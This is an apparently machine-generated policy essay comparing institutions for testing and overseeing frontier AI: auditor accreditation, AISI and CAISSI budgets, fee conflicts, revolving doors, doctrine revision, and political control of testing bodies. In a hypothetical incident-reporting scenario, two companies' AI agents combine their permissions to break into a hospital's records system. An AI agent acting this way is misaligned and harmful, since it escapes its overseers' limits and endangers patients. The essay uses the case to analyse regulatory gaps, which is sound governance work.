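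Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures of success, so that they don't simply confirm the company's results. To check the auditors, they propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which would write standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. A government would have final approval of its standards. One way to inspect an audit would be to give another auditor the same access and see whether they reached the same conclusion. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for common standards, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

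The PCAOB's recent troubles are a warning for this plan, since the SEC controls the PCAOB's budget and board. Brundage and colleagues would give the new body several sources of funding and let more than one government appoint and remove board members. That would make it harder for one administration to take over the body, although the governments might disagree about whom to appoint.

The panel's November recommendations would have the state set the standards, and would divide the jobs more clearly than SB 813 does. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could also order an emergency shutdown. Independent verification would become mandatory during training, development and deployment, so verifiers could examine models that companies use only internally. The panel also wants a surcharge on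 auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service, which might give investigators some computing power that doesn't come from the company under investigation.

If a model passed its checks and then broke into a hospital's network, the company could blame the verifier, and the verifier could blame the state's standard. Neither SB 53 nor SB 813 creates an independent investigator like the NTSB to work out who was right. The agency that licensed the verifier would be a poor investigator, because it might find that it should never have granted the licence.

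## Expertise, funding and staff

Few people can test frontier models well, and laboratories, verifiers and government institutes already compete for them. An independent investigator for AI would have to recruit from the same group. Each new body adds to this competition, which is the strongest argument for the single-body model. Large tests also need expensive computing power. A country that splits its specialists and computing power among several bodies may leave none of them able to catch what a developer missed.

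### The case for pooling

Suppose a thorough test of a new model takes 12 specialists, four each in hacking, biology and deception, and a government can recruit only 30, ten in each subject. One body could test two models at once and have six people left to write standards. If the 30 were split evenly among three parallel bodies, each covering all three subjects, none could test even one model without help. But if each body took a single subject, together they could test two models at once. A shortage of specialists is therefore a strong argument against parallel bodies but a weaker one against dividing the work by subject.

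In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue for pooling expertise on police use of AI. A narrow tool such as face-matching software does one defined job, so its builders can measure its errors, and what one force learns about it helps the others. A general-purpose model will attempt anything an officer can describe in a prompt. Its ability to summarise incident reports well is only weak evidence that it can decide which emergency calls to answer first. Every use therefore needs its own tests, and Relins and Birks say the skill of designing them is among the scarcest in the field. They want one independent body to gather the evidence, decide which uses the police may adopt, and suspend permission if a change to a model makes the evidence out of date.

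Relins and Birks reject a distributed arrangement because the police already have one, and most of those involved cannot check suppliers' claims. This is a fair criticism of leaving the work to dozens of buyers with no specialists, but it doesn't show that one strong institute would do better than two. Relins and Birks also think the expertise to evaluate these models in police work does not exist yet, so the body they propose would have to train people as well as recruit them.

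They acknowledge that their own proposal could create "a different kind of opacity", because if one body employs most of the people who can evaluate a model, nobody else may be able to judge its evaluations. They propose that the body publish its methods, findings and reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to examine. That only works if some capable people still work elsewhere and can use the same model. A government that pooled its testers could reserve part of the budget for a small university team to rerun a sample of the tests with the same access.

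The cost of computing strengthens the case for pooling. An agent's score depends partly on how much text the tester lets it read and write, and the tester pays for that text. AISI found in 2026 that evaluators need large budgets to learn what recent models can do in hacking tests, and that raising the usual limits changes how capable agents look and how fast the best models seem to improve. An underfunded tester could therefore report that a model is weak when the test stopped too early. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in model access. At that price, CAISSI's annual budget would cover fewer than 40 such inquiries and leave nothing for salaries.

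Some of what a testing body needs is easy to share, however. In June 2026 AISI released parts of its testing software with a guide for organisations "building their own AISI". Britain may also have more people to train than the scarcity argument implies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the number of jobs in Britain's AI assurance industry at 12,500, though probably few of those people test frontier models. A new body would still need computing power and access to unreleased models, which are harder to share than software.

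### AISI and CAISSI compared

The British and American institutes do similar work with very different resources. DSIT, the UK science department that ran AISI until July, gave official figures for AISI's staff and testing in its annual report (DSIT, 2026). In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the two institutes' budgets and staff.

| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
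| Annual funding | Almost six times CAISSI's, or just under $90 million | About $15 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Testing | More than 30 models, according to its 2025–26 report | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements; can test in classified settings |
| Vulnerabilities credited in developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable | Several | None |

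The two institutes' testing figures are not directly comparable, because one counted models and the other counted evaluations, and a single model can go through several evaluations.

CAISI's $15 million consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. A House bill would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House appropriators would allow and still less than a quarter of AISI's. An earlier draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million. An early description of AISI, reproduced by GrantForward, lists £100 million in initial funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

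The developers' reports suggest that the extra money has bought results, but they are an imperfect measure because developers choose what to include and some of CAISSI's findings may be classified. Transformer describes CAISSI's small technical staff as some of the best in Washington. The two institutes also work together. In July they published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a month after the administration stopped CAISSI from releasing its own reports.

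AISI's budget has not guaranteed it access to models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Three months later the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had completed their reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to demand a model.

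By then British officials had spent weeks negotiating with the US government and the laboratories, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes his warning that a country reliant on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any such outcome is. CAISI is much smaller than AISI, but it belongs to the government with the most influence over American laboratories. Because there were institutes in two jurisdictions, at least one could keep testing during those 17 days.

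A reorganisation can also disrupt a central institute. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded DSIT and moved AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the Lords, expected the new department replacing much of DSIT to take 12 months to settle in, or about three generations of frontier models. He asked ministers to make sure AISI did not lose momentum in the meantime.

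### AISI's route from shared practice to standards

Two institutes can also give developers conflicting signals. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to AISI but objected that its methods differed from those of its US counterpart. Institutes can reduce this problem without merging. Ten institutes, including AISI and CAISSI, belong to an international network that completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026 (AISI, 2026).

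In a speech to the United Nations, Burnham committed the UK to working towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable AI. Three weeks later, on 12 October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which explains how the institute will contribute. AISI will draw on its three years of testing to identify the practices that developers most urgently need, then work them out with developers and others. The results could later inform formal technical standards, but AISI stresses that it is not trying to impose requirements.

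Suppose AISI and four laboratories agreed on a way to keep an agent's logs where the agent could not alter them. The laboratories could use it for a year while AISI tried to break it. A standards committee would then receive a method with a record of failures and repairs. JTC 21, the EU's committee, has often had to write rules for methods that nobody had settled. Trying methods out before standardising them would also let AISI's specialists help many companies and standards bodies without joining every committee.

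The drawback is that AISI needs the developers' goodwill. If a laboratory dislikes an expensive practice, AISI may hesitate to insist on it because the laboratory could withhold its next model. The practices that remain may then be the ones the laboratories already follow, and a committee could mistake them for the best available.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest dividing up the work of testing AI used in critical infrastructure. AISI would help set the requirements for testing firms, the UK Accreditation Service would certify the firms that met them, and those firms would do the testing. This would let AISI's scarce specialists influence the most tests. But ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff.

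### Who pays the testers

When a testing body is funded by appropriation, taxpayers pay, so no AI company can threaten to withdraw its money. The government of the day can still threaten to cut the funding, and CAISSI shows that legislators can also underfund a testing body without deciding to weaken it.

A compulsory levy makes the industry pay without letting any company opt out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it licenses, but Congress sets the amount, so a power company cannot withhold its share because it resents an inspection. A similar levy on public companies funds FASB. If the six companies in the White House accord had to fund a testing body with AISI's budget, they would pay an average of about $15 million each a year. They could still lobby to shrink the levy, and with so few payers, the failure of one would leave a large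 gap in the budget.

Member fees are a riskier source of funding for SAFA than for FINRA, because SAFA's members could leave, while FINRA's have little choice but to stay. If SAFA's three founders shared its costs equally, any of them could remove a third of the budget by leaving. SAFA could reduce this risk by requiring several years' payment in advance, much as Nguyen and colleagues propose for evaluators.

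Philanthropy can pay for work that neither governments nor companies would fund, but donors' priorities change, so it suits research better than permanent inspection. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, had raised £27 million and chosen 60 projects by February 2026. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists the project's backers, who include the British and Canadian institutes, Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services. Amazon's major investment in Anthropic matters less for a research grant than it would for an evaluation of one of Anthropic's models.

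The remaining option is a fee for each assessment. The accord uses a version of this, since every company hires its own external auditor. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the companies' freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence, because this avoids the usual problems of licensing. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promises. But the commission would probably learn of a broken promise from the report of an auditor chosen by the company.

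### What happened when bond issuers paid

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings. Around 1970 the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, which gave them a reason to please those companies.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's was already charging issuers when S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. Before then, S&P rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

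The increase in S&P's ratings was concentrated among bonds that would bring in larger fees or that had weaker credit quality, where S&P had the most to gain from leniency. This points to the fees as the cause, rather than a correction of ratings that had been too strict.

Ratings of more complicated products were badly wrong before the 2008 financial crisis. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debt that banks divide into safer and riskier slices. A leading agency had often adjusted its model's results so that a larger slice could receive the top rating, AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated products met only the agency's standard for the next grade down. The products with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Unlike the S&P comparison, this study cannot isolate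 the effect of who paid, because the agency's overconfidence in its own judgment could also explain the adjustments.

AI evaluators could face more pressure from clients than the credit rating agencies did. A rating agency has thousands of bond issuers as customers, whereas an evaluator of frontier models may have only five or six possible clients. Investors also eventually find out whether a borrower repays, but years may pass before anyone knows that a test missed a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

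A fee does less damage if the company cannot choose who receives it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. But it supports the California panel's suggestion that the state assign auditors, especially if someone also repeats a sample of their tests.

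Fees can put pressure even on a government reviewer. American drug companies pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more than $4 million for a full review, whatever the result, and in return the agency commits to deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA researchers disputed some of the data. An AI regulator that had to finish every review within 30 days might also be tempted to approve systems before investigating them fully.

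### Secondments and the revolving door

Government testing bodies need staff who know how AI laboratories work. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a commentary, argues that much more of the knowledge about AI safety is in the private sector. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which logs exist and which results a company is likely to leave out. AISI's early research directors included people who had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. DSIT also brought in outsiders through an Expert Exchange Programme and a team that recruits AI specialists.

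A secondment, in which an employer lends an employee for a fixed period, gives a government skills it could not afford to hire permanently. But a tester who will return to a company may not want to embarrass it. The tester also returns with knowledge of the government's methods, perhaps including held-out questions. The main US secondment programme, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, avoids part of this problem because it covers universities, other governments and some nonprofits but not AI companies.

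People who leave government for industry are sometimes tough on it beforehand. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers across 284 civil cases. On the whole, the prospect of a private job seemed to make them tougher, probably because law firms want to hire lawyers who win. By contrast, *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who later joined a company they had rated tended to give it better ratings than other agencies did.

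AI testers are more like the analysts, because the few laboratories whose models they test are among their most likely future employers. But a laboratory might value someone who had found serious faults in its models, so the prospect of a job there could make testers either more lenient or more rigorous.

Existing rules cover some of these conflicts. Under US ethics rules, new federal employees should normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. A criminal law bars them from matters that affect their own finances, so an engineer who still owned shares in a laboratory might have to sell them or step aside. Officials can join a company the day after they leave government, but they may never represent it before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on, and senior officials may not lobby their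 old agency for a year. For up to two years after leaving, British civil servants may need permission to take an outside job, and the government can require a waiting period or forbid lobbying.

These rules limit how governments can use the experts they recruit. If an institute had four biology specialists and two had recently left the same laboratory, only the other two could test that laboratory's models during the next year. A larger institute could find replacements more easily, which is another argument for pooling.

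Longer waiting periods might also discourage good candidates, who already accept lower pay than laboratories offer. American rating agencies follow a rule that is less of a burden on recruits. When an analyst leaves to work for a company they helped rate in the previous year, the agency must review those ratings. An AI institute could similarly have a different team repeat the tests that a departing evaluator had run on the new employer's models.

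## Revising rules that prove wrong

However carefully a government chooses and pays its experts, some of the rules they write will turn out to be wrong. Armies know this problem well, because they write doctrine in peacetime and may wait decades for a war to expose its faults. In the twentieth century, the French, German and American armies each had a central authority over doctrine, but they treated criticism of that doctrine very differently.

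### France between the wars

After 1918 the French army prepared for another long war, which it planned to win with massed artillery and tightly controlled attacks. Doughty notes in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* that the army's main manual, often called the "Gospel of the Army", stayed in use from 1921 to 1936.

For a while officers could question official doctrine in print. Theatrum Belli's *Regard historique sur l'expression du militaire*, by a retired French general, describes many books and articles in the 1920s on tanks, motor transport and air support. After General Maurice Gamelin became the army's designated wartime commander in 1935, only the high command could define doctrine, and officers needed the general staff's approval to publish military studies. According to Theatrum Belli, publication largely stopped almost immediately. But a French Ministry of Defence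 history says the victors of 1918 had already stifled military thought in the 1920s.

A recent date on a rule is weak evidence that anyone has corrected it. The French army replaced its manual in 1936, three years after Germany replaced its own, so France had the newer text when the Second World War began. But only four of the French manual's 177 pages dealt with cooperation between air and land forces, and in 1939 the French chief of staff still thought Germany's armoured divisions were an enormous mistake.

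In May 1940 the German and French armies each had roughly 2,400 tanks on the western front. Germany massed its armoured divisions, while France spread most of its tanks among eight armies. In a later book, Doughty blamed the defeat mainly on overcentralised command and rigid tactical doctrine, according to The Cove's review of it, *The Seeds of Disaster*.

The political scientist Elizabeth Kier offers a rival explanation in *Imagining War*. French politicians distrusted professional soldiers and had cut conscripts' service to one year by 1928. In Kier's account, the army responded with a defensive doctrine because of its culture, in which officers believed that short-service conscripts could only fight defensively. If most officers shared that belief, lifting the censorship might have changed little.

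Charles de Gaulle's experience suggests that critics can also harm their own case. In 1934, before the new restrictions, he published a proposal for an armoured force of 100,000 professional soldiers. Doughty argues that the row over professional soldiers then distracted France from the merits of large tank units. A researcher who proposed a better test for escaping AI agents might have similar trouble if the proposal also demanded a halt to AI development.

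### Germany's 57 committees

In 1919 General Hans von Seeckt set up 57 committees and subcommittees, with more than 500 officers, to study the war Germany had just lost. These figures come from the historian James Corum, cited in Łukasz Przybyło's chapter in the Estonian Yearbook of Military History's *The Past* (2020). Seeckt asked what situations the army had failed to foresee, how well its old ideas had coped, and which problems it still hadn't solved. The Truppenamt, a staff office that replaced the general staff banned by the Treaty of Versailles, combined the findings into a manual published in 1921.

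The army kept testing its ideas. In 1932 nearly 2,500 troops tried out radio communication using 80 sets. Officers also debated doctrine in the military press, which the high command did not strictly control.

Germany had some unusual advantages. A defeated army has more reason to question its methods than a victorious one. The treaty also limited the German army to 4,000 officers, so it could keep the most capable. It also left the army without large stocks of ageing weapons to maintain.

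Even so, senior officers could reject evidence they didn't like. In a 1937 exercise planned to last seven days, an armoured division destroyed its opponents by the third day. The commander-in-chief was so shocked that he overruled the umpires and awarded victory to the losing side.

The army also neglected strategy. Its staff college taught tactics for six hours a week and military history for four, but did not teach strategy as a subject. An American military attaché predicted that German forces would be formidable in battle but that their leaders would misunderstand the political and economic side of war. A review of AI incidents that examined only how agents escaped could likewise improve every technical control and still miss the commercial pressure that led a company to switch a control off.

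### Two American manuals

After the Vietnam War, General William DePuy, the first head of the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), wanted a new operations manual quickly. He gave most of the work to a few generals and a small staff known as the "boathouse gang". According to Herbert's *Deciding What Has to Be Done* (1988), DePuy largely shut out the Infantry School and the doctrine centre at Fort Leavenworth, where officers disagreed with him. He and two other generals rewrote the six main chapters over two days in November 1975.

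Outsiders who read the draft did catch one large omission. An officer in the Chemical Corps noticed that the draft did not mention chemical weapons, even though Soviet forces were well prepared to use them. Nobody at TRADOC headquarters knew enough to write the missing chapter, so the officer wrote it.

The U.S. Army approved the manual *FM 100-5, Operations* in July 1976 and sent out about 176,000 copies. That September Alexander Haig, NATO's supreme commander, warned DePuy that readers might come to see defence as an end in itself. DePuy replied that each commander could decide what to emphasise. Other critics thought the manual reduced war to weapons and numbers. The Army's first formal change, in April 1977, replaced one page and added an index, according to the manual's change sheet.

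William Lind, a Senate aide, was one outside critic. His article reached the Army journal *Military Review* six days after the manual was approved. In October another magazine accused TRADOC of trying to suppress the article, which *Military Review* published the following March.

General Donn Starry, who had helped write the manual, found perhaps its most serious gap after he took command of a corps in Germany in February 1976 and had to plan a real defence there. The manual explained how to fight the first wave of a Soviet attack but not how to deal with the forces behind it. Starry replaced DePuy at TRADOC in 1977.

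In late 1979 the Army's chief of staff ordered a revision, and Starry gave the job to Fort Leavenworth. Huba Wass de Czege, one of the main authors, recalls in *Lessons from the Past* that the writers consulted widely and studied critics' work as well as German and Soviet texts. TRADOC circulated a draft almost a year before the new manual appeared in August 1982. Most officers accepted it, but some wrongly thought it favoured attack over defence. Even before publication, the writers expected to need another edition, which followed in 1986.

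Historians disagree about why the 1976 manual failed. Herbert thinks officers rejected it partly because a small group had imposed it on them. Kaufman (2012), in *Continuity and Evolution*, credits the change mostly to Starry's ideas and authority and finds no direct evidence that the controversy caused it. Both could be right, since critics found many of the faults within months but could not order a new manual. The replacement came six years after the 1976 manual and almost three years after it was ordered.

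### What the three cases can prove

In the German and American cases, some of the people who could criticise the text also had to use it, but a correction took effect only when somebody with power over the text accepted it. France gave its critics much less room. The similarities between the German and American cases are a reason for any AI standards body to seek outside criticism. They are weak evidence on whether one body is better than several, because each army had one central authority, though France fits that description less clearly. Kungl. Krigsvetenskapsakademien's *The seeds of disaster*, a Swedish review of Doughty's book, describes a fragmented French high command whose members competed with each other.

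Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and doctrine was only one influence on what happened. In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch disputes Kier's account and argues that France and Britain failed to carry out their doctrines effectively. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen finds the balance of power between states more useful for explaining which doctrines countries chose.

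Luck also mattered. Early in 1940 the Allies captured German invasion plans and moved their strategic reserve north, away from Sedan, where the Germans later broke through. Przybyło thinks the German crossing there came very close to failing. If it had, historians might now praise French caution and cite German doctrine as an example of recklessness.

The American manuals were never tested against the Soviet attack they were meant to defeat. The 1982 manual succeeded in the sense that officers accepted it, but that doesn't show it would have won a war. AI companies might also welcome a revised safety standard that still missed the main danger.

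### How organisations keep rules current

A lessons-learned centre collects reports from people who use the rules and passes on what they learn. The US Army founded one in the 1980s to bring good ideas from the field to its schools and doctrine writers, and then back to units. Such a centre can't correct the rules itself, and armies often record a lesson without changing their behaviour. Modern War Institute's *What Is the US Military Preparing For* notes that armed forces often adapt well in combat but find it far harder in peacetime. AI rule-makers get evidence more often than peacetime armies do, such as the incidents that laboratories disclosed in the summer and autumn of 2026.

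People also have to feel safe reporting mistakes. American pilots can send confidential reports to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes names before sharing the reports. If a pilot files within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty for an accidental violation. CAISSI could run a similar system for AI, because it cannot fine companies and federal guidance already asks them to report near misses to it. But it could not promise protection from state prosecutors or private lawsuits without a new law.

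Scheduled reviews make an organisation look at a rule even if nobody has complained. The intervals vary widely.

| System | Normal interval | Faster route |
|---|---|---|
| US Army's main operations manual | Editions in 1976, 1982 and 1986, six and then four years apart | Replacement pages, first issued after ten months |
| ISO standards | Review at least every five years | An interim specification that needs only a simple majority and lasts up to six years |
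| US National Electrical Code | New edition every three years | An interim amendment, if three-quarters of the technical committee agree that it is both sound and urgent |
| US workplace safety rules | No fixed interval | An emergency standard that takes effect on publication, with six months to issue a permanent one |

Without a schedule, a rule can last far too long. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes the workplace rules, still enforces many chemical exposure limits that it adopted in 1971. The time between the Army's revisions has depended heavily on events. The War Department's *FM 100-5, Operations* (1941) replaced a tentative edition from 1939, but the last official edition before that dated from 1923.

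Interim guidance is useful when people need advice before the evidence is good enough for a full standard. ISO's interim specifications last three years, and the committee can renew them once. After that, ISO must turn the text into another kind of document or withdraw it. An interim specification would suit a first attempt at a test for AI agents, because companies could use it while everyone knew it might change.

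An emergency amendment is faster still, but regulators may have to write it before they understand what went wrong. Nine days after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual within three days. The order did not name the software at fault, and the second crash followed four months later. Courts can also block emergency rules, as the Supreme Court did in January 2022, about ten weeks after OSHA issued its emergency rule on Covid vaccination and testing.

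An expiry date stops a temporary rule from becoming permanent by default, but a useful rule may also lapse because nobody renews it. In July 2023 Congress let the law behind the federal security programme for high-risk chemical plants expire. The government lost its power to inspect those plants under the programme, although the chemicals were as dangerous as before. An expiry date is therefore safer if an older rule comes back into force when the temporary one lapses than if no rule replaces it.

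### A timeline for the incident-reporting rule

Suppose a rule requires developers to report any agent that acts outside its permissions. Agents from two companies break into a hospital's records system together. One agent is allowed to read a shared password store, and the other is allowed to log in to outside systems with any password it receives. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, so neither company has to file a report.

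The table compares how long two kinds of rule-maker might take to close this gap. The committee's voting and comment periods are the usual ISO ones, with the shortest period for a committee draft. All the other durations are assumptions, including the ten days before anyone notices the gap. The comparison also assumes that a law makes either text binding as soon as that text is published.

| Step | One body with emergency powers | Consensus committee |
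|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the gap | Day 10 (assumed) | Day 10 (assumed) |
| Work begins | Day 10 (assumed) | Day 94, after a 12-week vote |
| First draft | Day 15 (5 days, assumed) | Day 150 (8 weeks, assumed) |
| First comments close | Day 18 (3 days, assumed) | Day 206, after 8 weeks |
| Revised draft | Included in the next step | Day 248 (6 weeks, assumed) |
| Wider enquiry closes | None | Day 332, after 12 weeks |
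| Final draft | Included in the next step | Day 374 (6 weeks, assumed) |
| Approval | Day 20 (2 days, assumed) | Day 430, after an 8-week vote |
| New rule takes effect | Day 20 | Day 472, after 6 weeks of editing |
| Emergency rule expires or becomes permanent | Day 200 (180 days, assumed) | Does not apply |

The single body acts 452 days sooner. If agents caused this kind of incident once every 30 days, about 15 would happen in that time. Companies would have to report them under the emergency rule but not under the committee's old one. The committee could finish by day 276 if it skipped the committee draft and the enquiry led to no technical changes. It could also take much longer than 472 days, as JTC 21's missed deadlines suggest.

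Rushing would do more harm if the emergency wording were bad. Suppose the drafters, with five days to write, told companies to report every time their agents exchanged a password with another company's agent. If agents did this legitimately 10,000 times a day, the body would receive 1.8 million useless reports before the rule expired. Reports of the hospital break-ins would be mixed in with these, and investigators might never find them. An engineer at almost any of the companies could have pointed out the problem, but might not have seen the draft in the three days allowed for comments.

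### Defending a text and living with several

A body that can correct its rule on day 21 may still be reluctant to, because it would have to admit a mistake it made in an emergency, when people were paying most attention. Officials also become attached to their work. In 1979, with critics still attacking the 1976 manual, DePuy listed it among his three most important contributions at TRADOC.

Inviting corrections is not enough if the people who wrote the rules decide which corrections to accept. In its 1982 manual, the U.S. Army asked readers to suggest changes on a standard form and give reasons, but the forms went to the college that had written the manual. An AI standards body could let outside testers demand a written answer within 30 days, and let someone other than the drafters hear appeals. It could also have outsiders review each emergency rule before it expires. These measures would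 use up some of the time saved by having a single body, but they need not delay the emergency rule itself.

With several rule-makers, someone who has no reason to defend a mistake is more likely to find it. One state might notice the gap in the reporting rule because the hospital was in that state, and amend its own law while the others waited. The old and new versions would be in force at the same time. This already happens with the National Electrical Code, because states adopt new editions at different times and some are several editions behind. Electricians can cope because each building stands in only one state, but a company that offers the same AI model in every state has to follow all the versions at once.

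Some differences between states' rules matter more than others. If one state required a report within 48 hours and another within 15 days, a company could satisfy both by reporting within 48 hours. If the states defined an incident differently, it could still comply by reporting under each definition. The worst case would be two rules that no company could obey together, such as one requiring it to delete a rogue agent immediately and another requiring it to keep the agent intact for investigators. The two states would have to agree in advance which rule took priority.

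## Accountability and concentration of power

A bad rule is hardest to correct when the people who benefit from it also control its revision. In a single public body those people may be politicians, and in an industry body they may be the largest companies. Dividing the work among many bodies makes it harder for anyone to control all of it. But companies can then look for the most lenient body, and nobody is accountable for a danger that all of the bodies missed.

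### Political control of the federal testing centre

During 2026 the White House tightened its control over CAISI, the federal testing centre now called CAISSI. In April it forced out the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes this to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. In May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test new models before release, but it deleted the page within a week. Reuters could not get an explanation for the deletion (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026).

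White House officials ordered the page deleted while they were still finishing an executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the executive order. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation. Some officials suspected that he wanted more say over testing.

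It is reasonable to withhold some assessments, since a detailed account of what a model can hack might help attackers. But a pause for the transition should have ended with it, and CAISSI was still not publishing in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The main exception was a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration did not say why. CAISI still had no permanent director in November, when two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think closeness to the president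 could bring the centre influence and money. Britain's experience gives some support to the view that closeness can help. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and the institute has kept publishing since it moved into the prime minister's office.

CAISI also had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about models. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. CAISI had apparently run its own tests days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI had just as little influence when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

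This weakens the claim that a single body makes accountability clearer. The public could blame the president for restricting Mythos, but it could not tell whether the test results supported the restriction, because no law required anyone to follow CAISI's findings or explain why they had not. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law. Transformer expects this to make the centre harder for a hostile administration to dismantle, but officials could still ignore its advice.

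### The undisclosed framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. It did not disclose the text, the measures it would use or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the text, the participants' names and the framework's legal basis, and sued four federal bodies on 1 September.

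Allen (2026) makes the nonprofit's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. He argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers can have them, with no oversight from Congress. He adds that this administration has already retaliated against AI companies.

The White House responded that parts of the process have to stay secret because security tests may involve classified information. A spokesperson added that officials would not "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports that the benchmark for deciding which models the framework covers is classified, but the framework itself is not.

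On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that this came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official index, which lists the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 other records, mostly emails, that tell laboratories which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government's grounds included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations.

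The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so it is hard to reconcile with earlier accounts that describe the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified parts of the framework later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

Seven pages cannot hold many test questions, so even if every test must stay secret, the government could probably publish who decides, how long a review takes and how a company can challenge the result. It could still withhold the benchmark, as FINRA does with its exam questions. Without those facts about the process, a company facing a long delay cannot tell whether a rival with better political connections got easier terms.

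### Cohere's cartel charge

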